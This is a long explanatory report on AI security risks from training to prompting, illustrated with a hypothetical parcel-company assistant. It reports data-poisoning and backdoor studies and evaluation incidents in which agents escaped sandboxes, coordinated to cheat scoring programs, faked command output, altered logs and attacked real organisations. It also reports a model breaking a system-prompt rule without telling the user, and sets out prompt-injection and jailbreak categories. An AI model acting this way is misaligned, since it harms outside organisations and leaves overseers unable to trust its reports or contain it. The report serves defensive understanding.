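Fewer people can alter fine-tuning data than can publish on the web, but they include a provider's contractors, a deployer's employees, and anyone who publishes a dataset that others reuse. Each example also has more influence because the datasets are small. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Above that threshold, models complied with around 80% of harmful requests that contained the trigger planted in the poisoned examples, and fewer than 15% of those without it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned the trigger, but it answered only "Sure".

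Poisoning can be limited to a single task. In *PoisonForge* (2026), fine-tuning models on ten poisoned examples changed their answers on the chosen task and almost nowhere else. The models also inserted content that wasn't in those examples. In one test, the examples mentioned seven different years, but the models inserted an average of 39. If the parcel company blocked only the seven years it found in the data, it would miss most of the bad answers.

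Poisoned data may look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still developed the preference. The team tried 11 ways to clean the data, and none reliably prevented this. One used an AI reviewer that knew exactly how the attack worked, and another used a different model to reword every answer.

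Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, so the experiments assume far more control than an attacker with a few documents would have. The effect depended on the proportion of poisoned answers. Mixing 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixtures were 40% poisoned. Questioning the models after training sometimes revealed the preference, though less often when a trigger was needed to activate it.

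Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on those lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 normal lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

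Their explanation is that the number task and the name always occurred together in the first dataset, so nothing in training tied the hidden habit to the name in particular. The normal lists contained the same task without Michael or the habit, so the name became the distinguishing feature. A provider that tested the suspicious lists alone would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would have had to test a model trained on the final mixture, using a prompt that mentioned Michael.

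These experiments show why there is no single threshold for how much poisoned data is dangerous. A fixed number of examples can be enough to teach a model a simple trigger, since clean text rarely contradicts it. When the poisoned data teaches a general preference, each clean answer may counteract it, so the proportion of poisoned data matters more. In the experiment with Michael, the contrast between the two sets of lists created the backdoor.

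### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one is attacking it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found that training on a handful of harmful examples removed much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Training on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened refusals, though less. The parcel company could therefore make its assistant less safe by training it on thousands of polite replies about late parcels.

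Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour well outside that task, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

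OpenAI researchers later looked for the cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they reported a pattern of internal activity that also occurred when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced more harmful answers, and suppressing it produced fewer. This supports the idea that the model had learned to write like a bad character, a role it already knew from pretraining. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

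One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. This is meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. Clarke and colleagues tried this with examples of an assistant gaming its tests. When they mixed in normal answers, the rate of harmful responses under the instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The rate stayed about the same under an ordinary system prompt, so a test that used only that prompt would have missed the increase.

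A company should run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning, using the system prompt it plans to deploy. Comparing the results can show whether the model now answers requests it used to refuse, or whether its behaviour has changed more broadly. Like other standard tests, this comparison will usually miss a backdoor.

### Preference training needs different checks

If an answer in an instruction dataset promises €500 for a late parcel, a reviewer can compare it with company policy and delete it. In a preference dataset, however, both answers in a comparison may be acceptable. If a dishonest evaluator always prefers the answer that recommends a particular courier, no single choice looks wrong, so a reviewer would have to examine that evaluator's choices together to notice the pattern.

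Developers can check preference data by asking other people to repeat some of the comparisons and by looking for evaluators whose choices differ consistently from everyone else's. They can also test the reward model directly, using pairs of answers where they know which is better. These checks catch crude or frequent manipulation but may miss a rare trigger. Rando and Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) that corrupted preference data can plant a trigger that switches off a model's refusals.

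Honest evaluators cause problems too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A model trained on such choices learns to agree with users. The parcel assistant might then accept a customer's mistaken claim about the refund rules. If most people share the preference, repeating the comparisons wouldn't expose the problem, so developers also need questions whose correct answers they have established independently.

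### Compression can change a tested model

Before release, a provider may compress the model so it runs faster and needs less memory. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with less precision. If the compressed model keeps only one decimal place, weights of 0.37 and 0.42 both become 0.4. Each change is small, but there are billions of them, and their combined effect can change the model's behaviour.

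Some changes to a model undo earlier safety work. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that when the unlearning method also tried to preserve general abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the material they were supposed to forget. After compression to four bits per weight, they kept an average of 83%. Compression rounds the weights, and unlearning had changed many of them so little that rounding erased the change.

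A model's supplier can also exploit the difference between the original and compressed versions. Batzolis and colleagues describe models that seem harmless at full precision but behave differently after quantization. They also warn that merging models by averaging their weights can pass a backdoor from one to another. Tests on the original weights can miss both problems. The provider, or the parcel company if it compresses a downloaded model itself, therefore needs to repeat its safety and memorisation tests on the version that will answer customers.

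## What can go wrong in testing, distribution and operation?

After training, a provider tests the model, packages it, delivers it to customers and keeps it running for months or years. Each of these steps can add a weakness that the model did not have after training. Testing itself also caused damage in 2026, when models under evaluation broke into the systems of real organisations.

### What an evaluation can reveal

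An evaluation gives a model chosen tasks and scores the results. One success shows that the model can do something, but showing that it won't do something is much harder. Suppose the parcel company runs 1,000 test conversations and sees no wrongful refund. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company therefore can't rule out a rate just under 0.3% with 95% confidence, and at 10,000 conversations a day that rate would mean nearly 30 wrongful refunds daily. This estimate also assumes that real customers write like the testers.

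Test questions can also leak into the training data, so that a high score partly reflects memorization. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend keeping some questions private for this reason. Batzolis and colleagues give red teaming its own stage in their map because it measures how well a model withstands attack, while other evaluations mostly measure what it can do. They warn that attackers can misuse a red team's findings, and that someone can build a model to pass safety tests and still do harm in use.

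A test result also applies only to the configuration tested. After the July incident described below, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during a hacking test. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Testing only the bare model would therefore have greatly overstated the product's danger, while results from the product alone would have understated what the model might do without those protections. For the same reason, the provider's results can't replace the parcel company's own tests of its assistant.

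### How tests reached real organisations

In cybersecurity evaluations, a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text called a flag. Providers run these evaluations to learn how dangerous a model could be, so they usually switch off the safeguards that would block an attack. They rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the model's actions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their sandbox during an evaluation in July. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

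The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet. One OpenAI team saw signs of both problems in late May, but when heavy agent activity knocked out the service on 4 July, the leaders handling the outage did not know what those signs meant. Their staff rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

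OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. Both organisations study risks from AI. The investigators published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reported in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

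The design of the test contributed to this. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the right flag by cheating. But the test's published description mentioned a further check on how a model had found the flag, and many agents kept attacking to get past it. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't include that check, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

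The investigators also found false command output in more than 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, because agents had developed a way to make one command look like another. Greenblatt describes the cases they saw as easily noticed trials, and the investigators found few attempts to deceive people. Even so, a test record is less trustworthy if the model under test can alter it. The investigation covered almost no activity outside that one week, and it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report.

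OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases among 141,006 test runs. The models didn't have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the test machines with internet access, although the prompt told the models they had none. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data from a live database.

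Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic couldn't immediately reach the third. The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest of these cases had gone undetected for about three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no others as serious.

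Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation in their written reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of its attack and edited the evidence it saw. The model hardly changed its behavior when the signs of a real network were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. One of its newer monitors, a program that reads models' reasoning for signs of danger, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning made the setting look simulated.

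Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this serious. None had combined conflicting signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When the company built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure is an uncertain guide to what they would do on a real network.

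Testers can't always cut off a model's internet access, because some want to see how it behaves online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted against real people and organisations in the institute's tests. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

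Tests unrelated to hacking can go wrong in the same way. In October 2026 the company Trajectory Labs told agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon never to stop or give up, then asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems from a mathematics benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that about 40 agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours to the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Some posed as Epoch's staff. After the testers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, several agents looked for ways back to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs admitted it had not asked Epoch's permission, and now recommends full isolation for such tests.

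The incidents had different causes, but several of the set-ups shared faults. Some tasks had no legitimate solution and no accepted way to give up. Anthropic's prompts didn't list permitted targets and were wrong about internet access. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it has refined its monitors with hindsight from the incident. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

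The parcel company can take similar precautions on a small scale. It can test refunds on a copy of the payment system, using invented customers and credentials that don't work on the real system. It should also test the assistant on complaints it can't resolve, and count handing them to a person as correct.

### How a model file can run code

After a model passes its tests, someone has to copy it to the computers that will run it. Weights are only numbers, but a model file may also contain instructions. Python's Pickle format, long common for sharing models, saves an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and those steps can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious file can therefore run code that steals passwords before anyone uses the model.

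*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. Others using the same weakness were still turning up a year later, despite new protections. Attackers can get around some fixes by using old file formats. For example, newer versions of Keras, a machine-learning library, have a safe mode that blocks hidden code, but Keras has continued to load files from older versions without that protection.

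Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, remove this danger from the weights but not from scripts that come with them. In May 2026, security researchers described a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face whose loading script installed data-stealing software on Windows computers.

Public model hubs let a single upload reach thousands of developers, some of whom build other models on it. A hub account is therefore valuable to an attacker, who could use it to replace a trusted model's files without changing the model's name. During the July attack, an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online. All 14 gave permission to change files.

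Models also depend on ordinary software packages, which an installer may fetch automatically. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. PyTorch's developers kept a genuine package of the same name in their own collection, but the installer gave priority to PyPI. Developers who installed a test version of PyTorch could therefore receive the attackers' package, which sent out usernames and private files.

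In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 exploited a similar trust in names. A fictional company's files included instructions for new employees to install a package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package collected the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into a database.

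This happened between April and July, and Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July. The incident was small, but an hour was enough for the theft because the automated scanner installed the package without human approval. Removing the package from PyPI prevented further installations but could not undo it. A company can reduce this risk by installing only approved versions from its own store and scanning new packages on machines that hold no credentials.

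### What signatures and bills of materials prove

Several checks help a recipient decide whether to trust a model file:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches the fingerprint the publisher listed | Whether an attacker replaced both the file and the fingerprint |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved this exact file | Whether the file is safe, and whether someone stole the key |
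| AI bill of materials | Which models, datasets and software the supplier says it used | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Malware scan | The file contains nothing the scanner recognises | New malicious code, or a backdoor in the weights |

A signature mainly protects against changes made after signing, so if a provider unknowingly trains on poisoned data and signs the resulting model, the signature will still be valid. Batzolis and colleagues note that many models are still unsigned because the field lacks a widely adopted standard. Key theft is also a practical danger. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents obtained the signing key of the internal package service and used it to forge administrator credentials.

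A bill of materials is most useful after someone discovers a flaw. When the PyTorch flaw mentioned earlier became public, a company with complete bills of materials could have searched them for products that used a vulnerable version. But a dishonest supplier can forge a bill of materials, and attackers can use a very detailed one to learn which weaknesses to try.

### Serving a model

Serving a model means running it on computers that accept requests. A server that answers these requests is called an endpoint, and it is exposed if people who shouldn't have access can reach it. For example, an engineer at the parcel company might set up a downloaded model for a trial and put off adding a login. Strangers who find the address could then use the model at the company's expense, and perhaps also the help-page search connected to it.

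Such mistakes are easy to exploit. In the incidents Anthropic first disclosed, its models found no complex new flaws and relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, endpoints without a login, and a debugging page that displayed credentials. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company, so small organisations can't count on being overlooked.

A leaked key has much the same effect as a missing login. If the parcel company puts its provider's API key in its web page's code, any visitor can copy the key and send requests at the company's expense. The company should keep the key on its own server, limit the key's permissions, set a spending cap on it, and replace it regularly.

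A company's own agents can overload a service, just as floods of messages from outsiders can. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July began with sustained activity by agents in its research systems. A limit on each user's requests would not stop an assistant that keeps repeating the same search, so the parcel company also needs a limit on tool calls in each conversation.

Sharing hardware between customers creates another weakness. A server may store intermediate results from text it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Batzolis and colleagues warn that if customers share these stored results, one customer's context can leak into text generated for another. Storing each customer's results separately prevents this but uses more memory and computing time.

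### Copying a model through its answers

A user can also copy part of a model just by asking it questions, and some attacks recover actual weights. Near the end of its calculation, a language model multiplies a list of h numbers by a large table of weights to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. V is usually much larger than h, so the V scores can't vary independently. With enough complete sets of scores, an attacker can work out h, and then most of what the table contains.

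*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes an attack that extracted one layer from each of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, by querying them. The attack cost less than $20 and recovered the layers up to a mathematical transformation. It needs detailed information about the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which a provider can restrict.

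Restricting scores doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's figures, that averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary users. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting queries and looking for anomalies, but in a case like this a provider would have to look for patterns across accounts. Distillation can copy a model's behaviour without its safeguards, because answers to harmless questions contain few refusals to learn from.

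### Updates and drift

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. The parcel company might test its assistant on Monday and be running a different model on Tuesday, one that agrees with customers more readily under the same system prompt. Updates to downloaded models and software can also arrive automatically. Batzolis and colleagues give updates a separate stage because they often come through an established channel without manual review, and an attacker who controls that channel can exploit customers' trust in it.

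Even a well-intentioned update can cause problems. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

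The parcel company can reduce its exposure by requesting a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one. It can then repeat its tests before switching to a new version and keep the old one as a fallback. Once the provider retires the old version, the company can no longer use it, so it still needs to plan for the change.

The assistant can also become less reliable while its model stays the same, a problem known as drift. A courier may introduce new tracking codes, for example, or fraudsters may start attaching AI-generated photographs of broken vases. The assistant would still do well on the original test questions, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. To detect it, staff could check a random sample of recent refunds each week and add any mistakes to the tests.

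### Logs and feedback

To investigate any of these problems, a company needs records. Anthropic found its four incidents months later only because it had kept the transcripts. But the parcel company's logs would also collect customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps card numbers. Even if the assistant's database hides one customer's address from another, the logs expose it when every employee can search them. The company can remove details it doesn't need, restrict who reads the logs and delete them after a fixed period. Deleting them sooner protects customers better but may destroy the evidence of an attack before anyone looks for it.

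Monitoring can also miss conversations it should cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons, but they did not run on conversations in which contractors gave feedback on the models. To catch such a gap, a company needs to check that its filter works and also compare the number of conversations the filter has examined with the number that took place.

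Feedback from customers can become training data for a later model. Like the false feedback discussed earlier, honest feedback can teach that model the wrong behavior. For example, customers may give the highest ratings to conversations that end in a refund, and a model trained on those ratings could become more generous than the company's policy allows. Batzolis and colleagues divide this loop between collecting the feedback, choosing the training data and managing the process that connects them, rather than treating it as a separate stage. If a different team handles each part, each may assume that another has checked for manipulation. Someone has to compare the ratings with the company's rules before they are used for training.

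### Retirement

A model can remain a risk after a company stops using it. Batzolis and colleagues list three dangers: old weights may contain private data that someone can extract, API keys may remain valid, and an attacker may claim the retired model's name. An attacker can exploit the name because many programs fetch models from a hub by author and model name. If the author deletes the account and a stranger registers the same account name, those programs may download the stranger's file the next time they start.

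In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks registered abandoned author names on Hugging Face and got their own code to run in Google and Microsoft cloud services that still offered the models previously published under those names. A program that specifies the model version by its hash would reject a replacement. The parcel company could also keep its own copy of any model it depends on.

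RAND assigns controls for retiring a system to the design and operation stages. Including design makes sense because a company can delete old data and cancel old keys more reliably if it has recorded from the start where they are. For the parcel assistant, that record would include the provider's API key, the refund tool's credentials, the mailbox login, the search index, the logs and any fine-tuned weights. A provider cannot recall weights it has already published, because anyone may have copied them.

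### One compromised release pipeline

Many companies use an automated pipeline to build, test and install each new version of their software. The pipeline often has permission to change several of the safeguards described above. Batzolis and colleagues describe what could happen if an attacker gained control of such a pipeline, and their example is easy to apply to the parcel company.

The attacker first adds a poisoned model to the next release. The company's tests might catch it, so the attacker alters the test records to show a pass. The output filter might block the model's strange replies, so the attacker switches the filter off in the settings. The monitoring system might detect a rise in refunds, so the attacker suppresses its alerts. Staff would see a routine update, a passed test and no alarms. The attacker needs access only to one pipeline, because it controls releases, testing,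 filtering and monitoring.

The scenario is hypothetical, but the first step is realistic. Smith and Ingram describe errors in the public release pipeline of TensorFlow, another widely used machine-learning library, that would have let an attacker create malicious releases. A signature might not help, because if the pipeline holds the signing key, it will sign the poisoned model like any other.

The remedy is to keep some safeguards outside the pipeline's control. One team can sign a model after checking the test results at their source, and a separate system with its own credentials can store the logs and send the alerts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend this separation of duties against insiders, and it works against stolen credentials for the same reason. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents altered some action logs, but the transcripts that investigators later read did not come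 from those logs. At the parcel company, the €200 refund limit would still hold after the attack only if the pipeline had no permission to change the payment software.

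## What can go wrong in the prompt?

The parcel company can test its model and prompt template before launch, but each prompt is completed only when a customer writes in. By then, the prompt also contains text from people the company has never dealt with. Some failures at this stage come from the company's own wording, and others come from text that an outsider placed where the software would pick it up.

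### How software turns a template into tokens

For the customer with the broken vase, the software combines the system prompt with stored notes about the customer, two passages from the help pages, last week's email and the new message, then adds each tool result as it arrives. It also inserts special tokens that mark where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins.

A program called a tokenizer converts everything in the prompt into a single list of numbers, one for each token. Suppose the list for the vase has 2,200 tokens: 900 of instructions, 450 of help pages, 300 from the courier's tracking record, 50 of stored notes, 100 from the customer's message and 400 from the email. The model passes all 2,200 through the same weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is, so both the instructions and the email affect the result.

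The markers help because the provider trains the model to give more weight to the system prompt than to text inside an email. The model tends to do this, but nothing in its calculation enforces it. A sentence in the email that closely resembles the instructions the model has learned to follow can make a refund request the most likely continuation, even though the company's rules forbid the refund.

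### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Web programmers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose the company's website lets visitors search by surname and pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a surname can then change what the database does. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank for the surname and sends the visitor's text separately. The database only compares that text with stored surnames, so it can't run it as a command.

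In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He accepts that the two look alike, since in both a system treats data as instructions. In his example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. But a database has separate operations for executing a command and reading a value, and parameterised queries rely on that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate place for the CV where the text can only be read as data.

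He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, and a different kind of model might be able to separate instructions from data. OpenAI has conceded much the same, despite its commercial interest in a cure, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that they can only limit the damage a confusable model does. He endorses a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger can't pay herself a refund from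 the parcel company's account, so an assistant reading her email shouldn't be able to either. Meta's Agents Rule of Two places a similar limit on a whole session.

The rule makes the assistant less useful, because paying refunds in response to emails is part of what the company wants it for. David C suggests that the job may not suit a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which was described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases.

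### Flaws in the company's own instructions

Developers can make a prompt vulnerable before any outsider touches it, commonly by putting secrets in the system prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that users may recover, never as secure storage. Users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot extracted its confidential instructions, along with its internal code name, Sydney, within days of its launch in February 2023. A leak does little harm if the parcel company's prompt only asks for polite, short answers, but it gives outsiders access to the refund tool if the prompt contains the tool's password. Business rules can be sensitive too. Customers who learn that the assistant doesn't ask for a photograph for claims below €30 can file false claims for €29.

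Another mistake is to rely on a rule that exists only as text. Anthropic gives an example in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. During internal use, the system prompt told a near-final version of the model that if its approved tools couldn't open a web page, it should tell the user and suggest alternatives, and not fetch the page through the command line. In at least one case, the model used the command line anyway. In its written reasoning, it first called the rule unambiguous, then argued that such a strict reading would be absurd. It didn't tell the user that it had broken the rule.

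The model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the internal responses that Anthropic monitored, although nobody was attacking it. That is rare, but a busy service may produce 10,000 responses a day. In another case, a version of the model tried to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, and the sandbox blocked the request. The parcel company should likewise enforce its €200 limit in the payment software, because a prompt can't stop a payment. The prompt can repeat the limit so that the assistant doesn't promise €300.

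Prompt changes can also reach customers untested. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit that had bypassed its review process. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI traced the posts to an update, live for 16 hours, in software upstream of the model, and said the underlying model was not the cause. A company that tests only when it changes models would not have tested either change.

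Even a trivial edit to a prompt can change a model's accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points. That model is small and old, and the figure is the extreme case, so the parcel company should expect much smaller effects. It still has good reason to number each version of the template and run the same test conversations on every version, several times each, since a model can answer the same prompt differently.

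Unclear instructions are the most common flaw. "Refund damaged parcels within 14 days" could mean that the customer has 14 days to complain or that the company has 14 days to pay. An employee would ask a colleague, but the assistant may apply different readings at different times. Rules can also conflict, as when one line asks for complete answers and another forbids delivery dates. A long conversation may exceed the amount of text the model can receive, and badly written software may then cut the oldest part, which contains the rules.

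### Injection, jailbreaks and leakage

People often use "prompt injection" for every attack that arrives as text. Four terms are worth keeping apart, because the attacker and the loss differ:

| Attack | Who writes the text | What the attacker gains | Example at the parcel company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user, in the chat window | Control over what the application does | A customer talks the assistant into a refund the rules forbid |
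| Indirect injection | An outsider, in material the software will load | The same control, through someone else's session | Hidden text in a forwarded email makes the assistant send out an address |
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | Content or help that the provider's safety rules forbid | Someone uses the parcel assistant to get instructions for a weapon |
| Prompt leakage | Usually the user | The hidden instructions and anything stored with them | A competitor copies the company's complaint rules |

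The categories overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that an attacker can use an injection to jailbreak a model, steal data, misuse tools or expose the prompt.

Indirect injection is usually the most dangerous kind for a business. A company can suspend the account of an attacker who uses direct injection, but in an indirect attack the account belongs to the victim, who may only have asked for a summary. Attackers could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, without the victim even asking for one.

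Resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. These tests measure whether a model obeys the wrong person. But in misuse tests, which measure whether a model obeys its own user when it shouldn't, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when run as an agent without the safeguards used in production.

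### Poisoned documents and memories

Retrieval lets an outsider place text in many prompts at once. The software usually converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the customer's question, and loads the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A poisoned passage therefore works only if the search selects it and the model then relies on its claims or follows its instructions.

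Neither test depends much on the size of the collection. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts to a collection of millions for each question they targeted, and the system gave their chosen answer about 90% of the time. The false texts only had to beat the handful of genuine passages on the same subject. The experiment assumes that an attacker can add documents and knows which questions to target, but the second condition is easy to meet for a company's most common questions.

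The parcel company writes its own help pages, but suppose it later adds resolved complaints to the search index so that the assistant can see how staff handled similar cases. Customers wrote half of that text, and any of them could plant a sentence that turns up in a stranger's conversation months later. Keeping customers' text in a separate index, with a label showing its source, would distinguish it from the company's own pages. The company also needs to remove outdated pages, since an old compensation rule can lead the model to a wrong answer just as a forged one can.

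Attackers can poison an assistant's memory too. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that attackers could use untrusted content to plant false long-term memories in ChatGPT, which then affected the user's later conversations. Such an attack is hard to trace because the harm can come long after the memory is planted. If a poisoned email arrives in March and the assistant pays a wrongful refund in June, the June records show only a note in the customer's file that the customer qualifies for automatic refunds. Investigators need to know when the note was written and what the model was reading at the time.

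The company can reduce the danger by limiting what the memory may hold. A preferred language or delivery address is useful to remember, but permission for a refund should come only from the company's own records. It can also set notes to expire after a fixed period. When several agents exchange messages, a planted instruction may spread from one to another, which Batzolis and colleagues call "adversarial prompt contagion".

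### Four defences and their costs

Most published figures for these defences come from tests with a fixed set of attacks, but studies have repeatedly found that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often.

**Ranking instructions by source.** The provider trains the model to obey the system prompt over the user, and the user over retrieved text and tool results. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and reported a 63% improvement in its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt. The training also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

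Providers have since taken this much further. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures of 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection for a recent model. The model failed about one in 35 tests of indirect injection, the kind of attack an assistant is exposed to when it reads strangers' emails, compared with one in 10,000 tests of direct injection.

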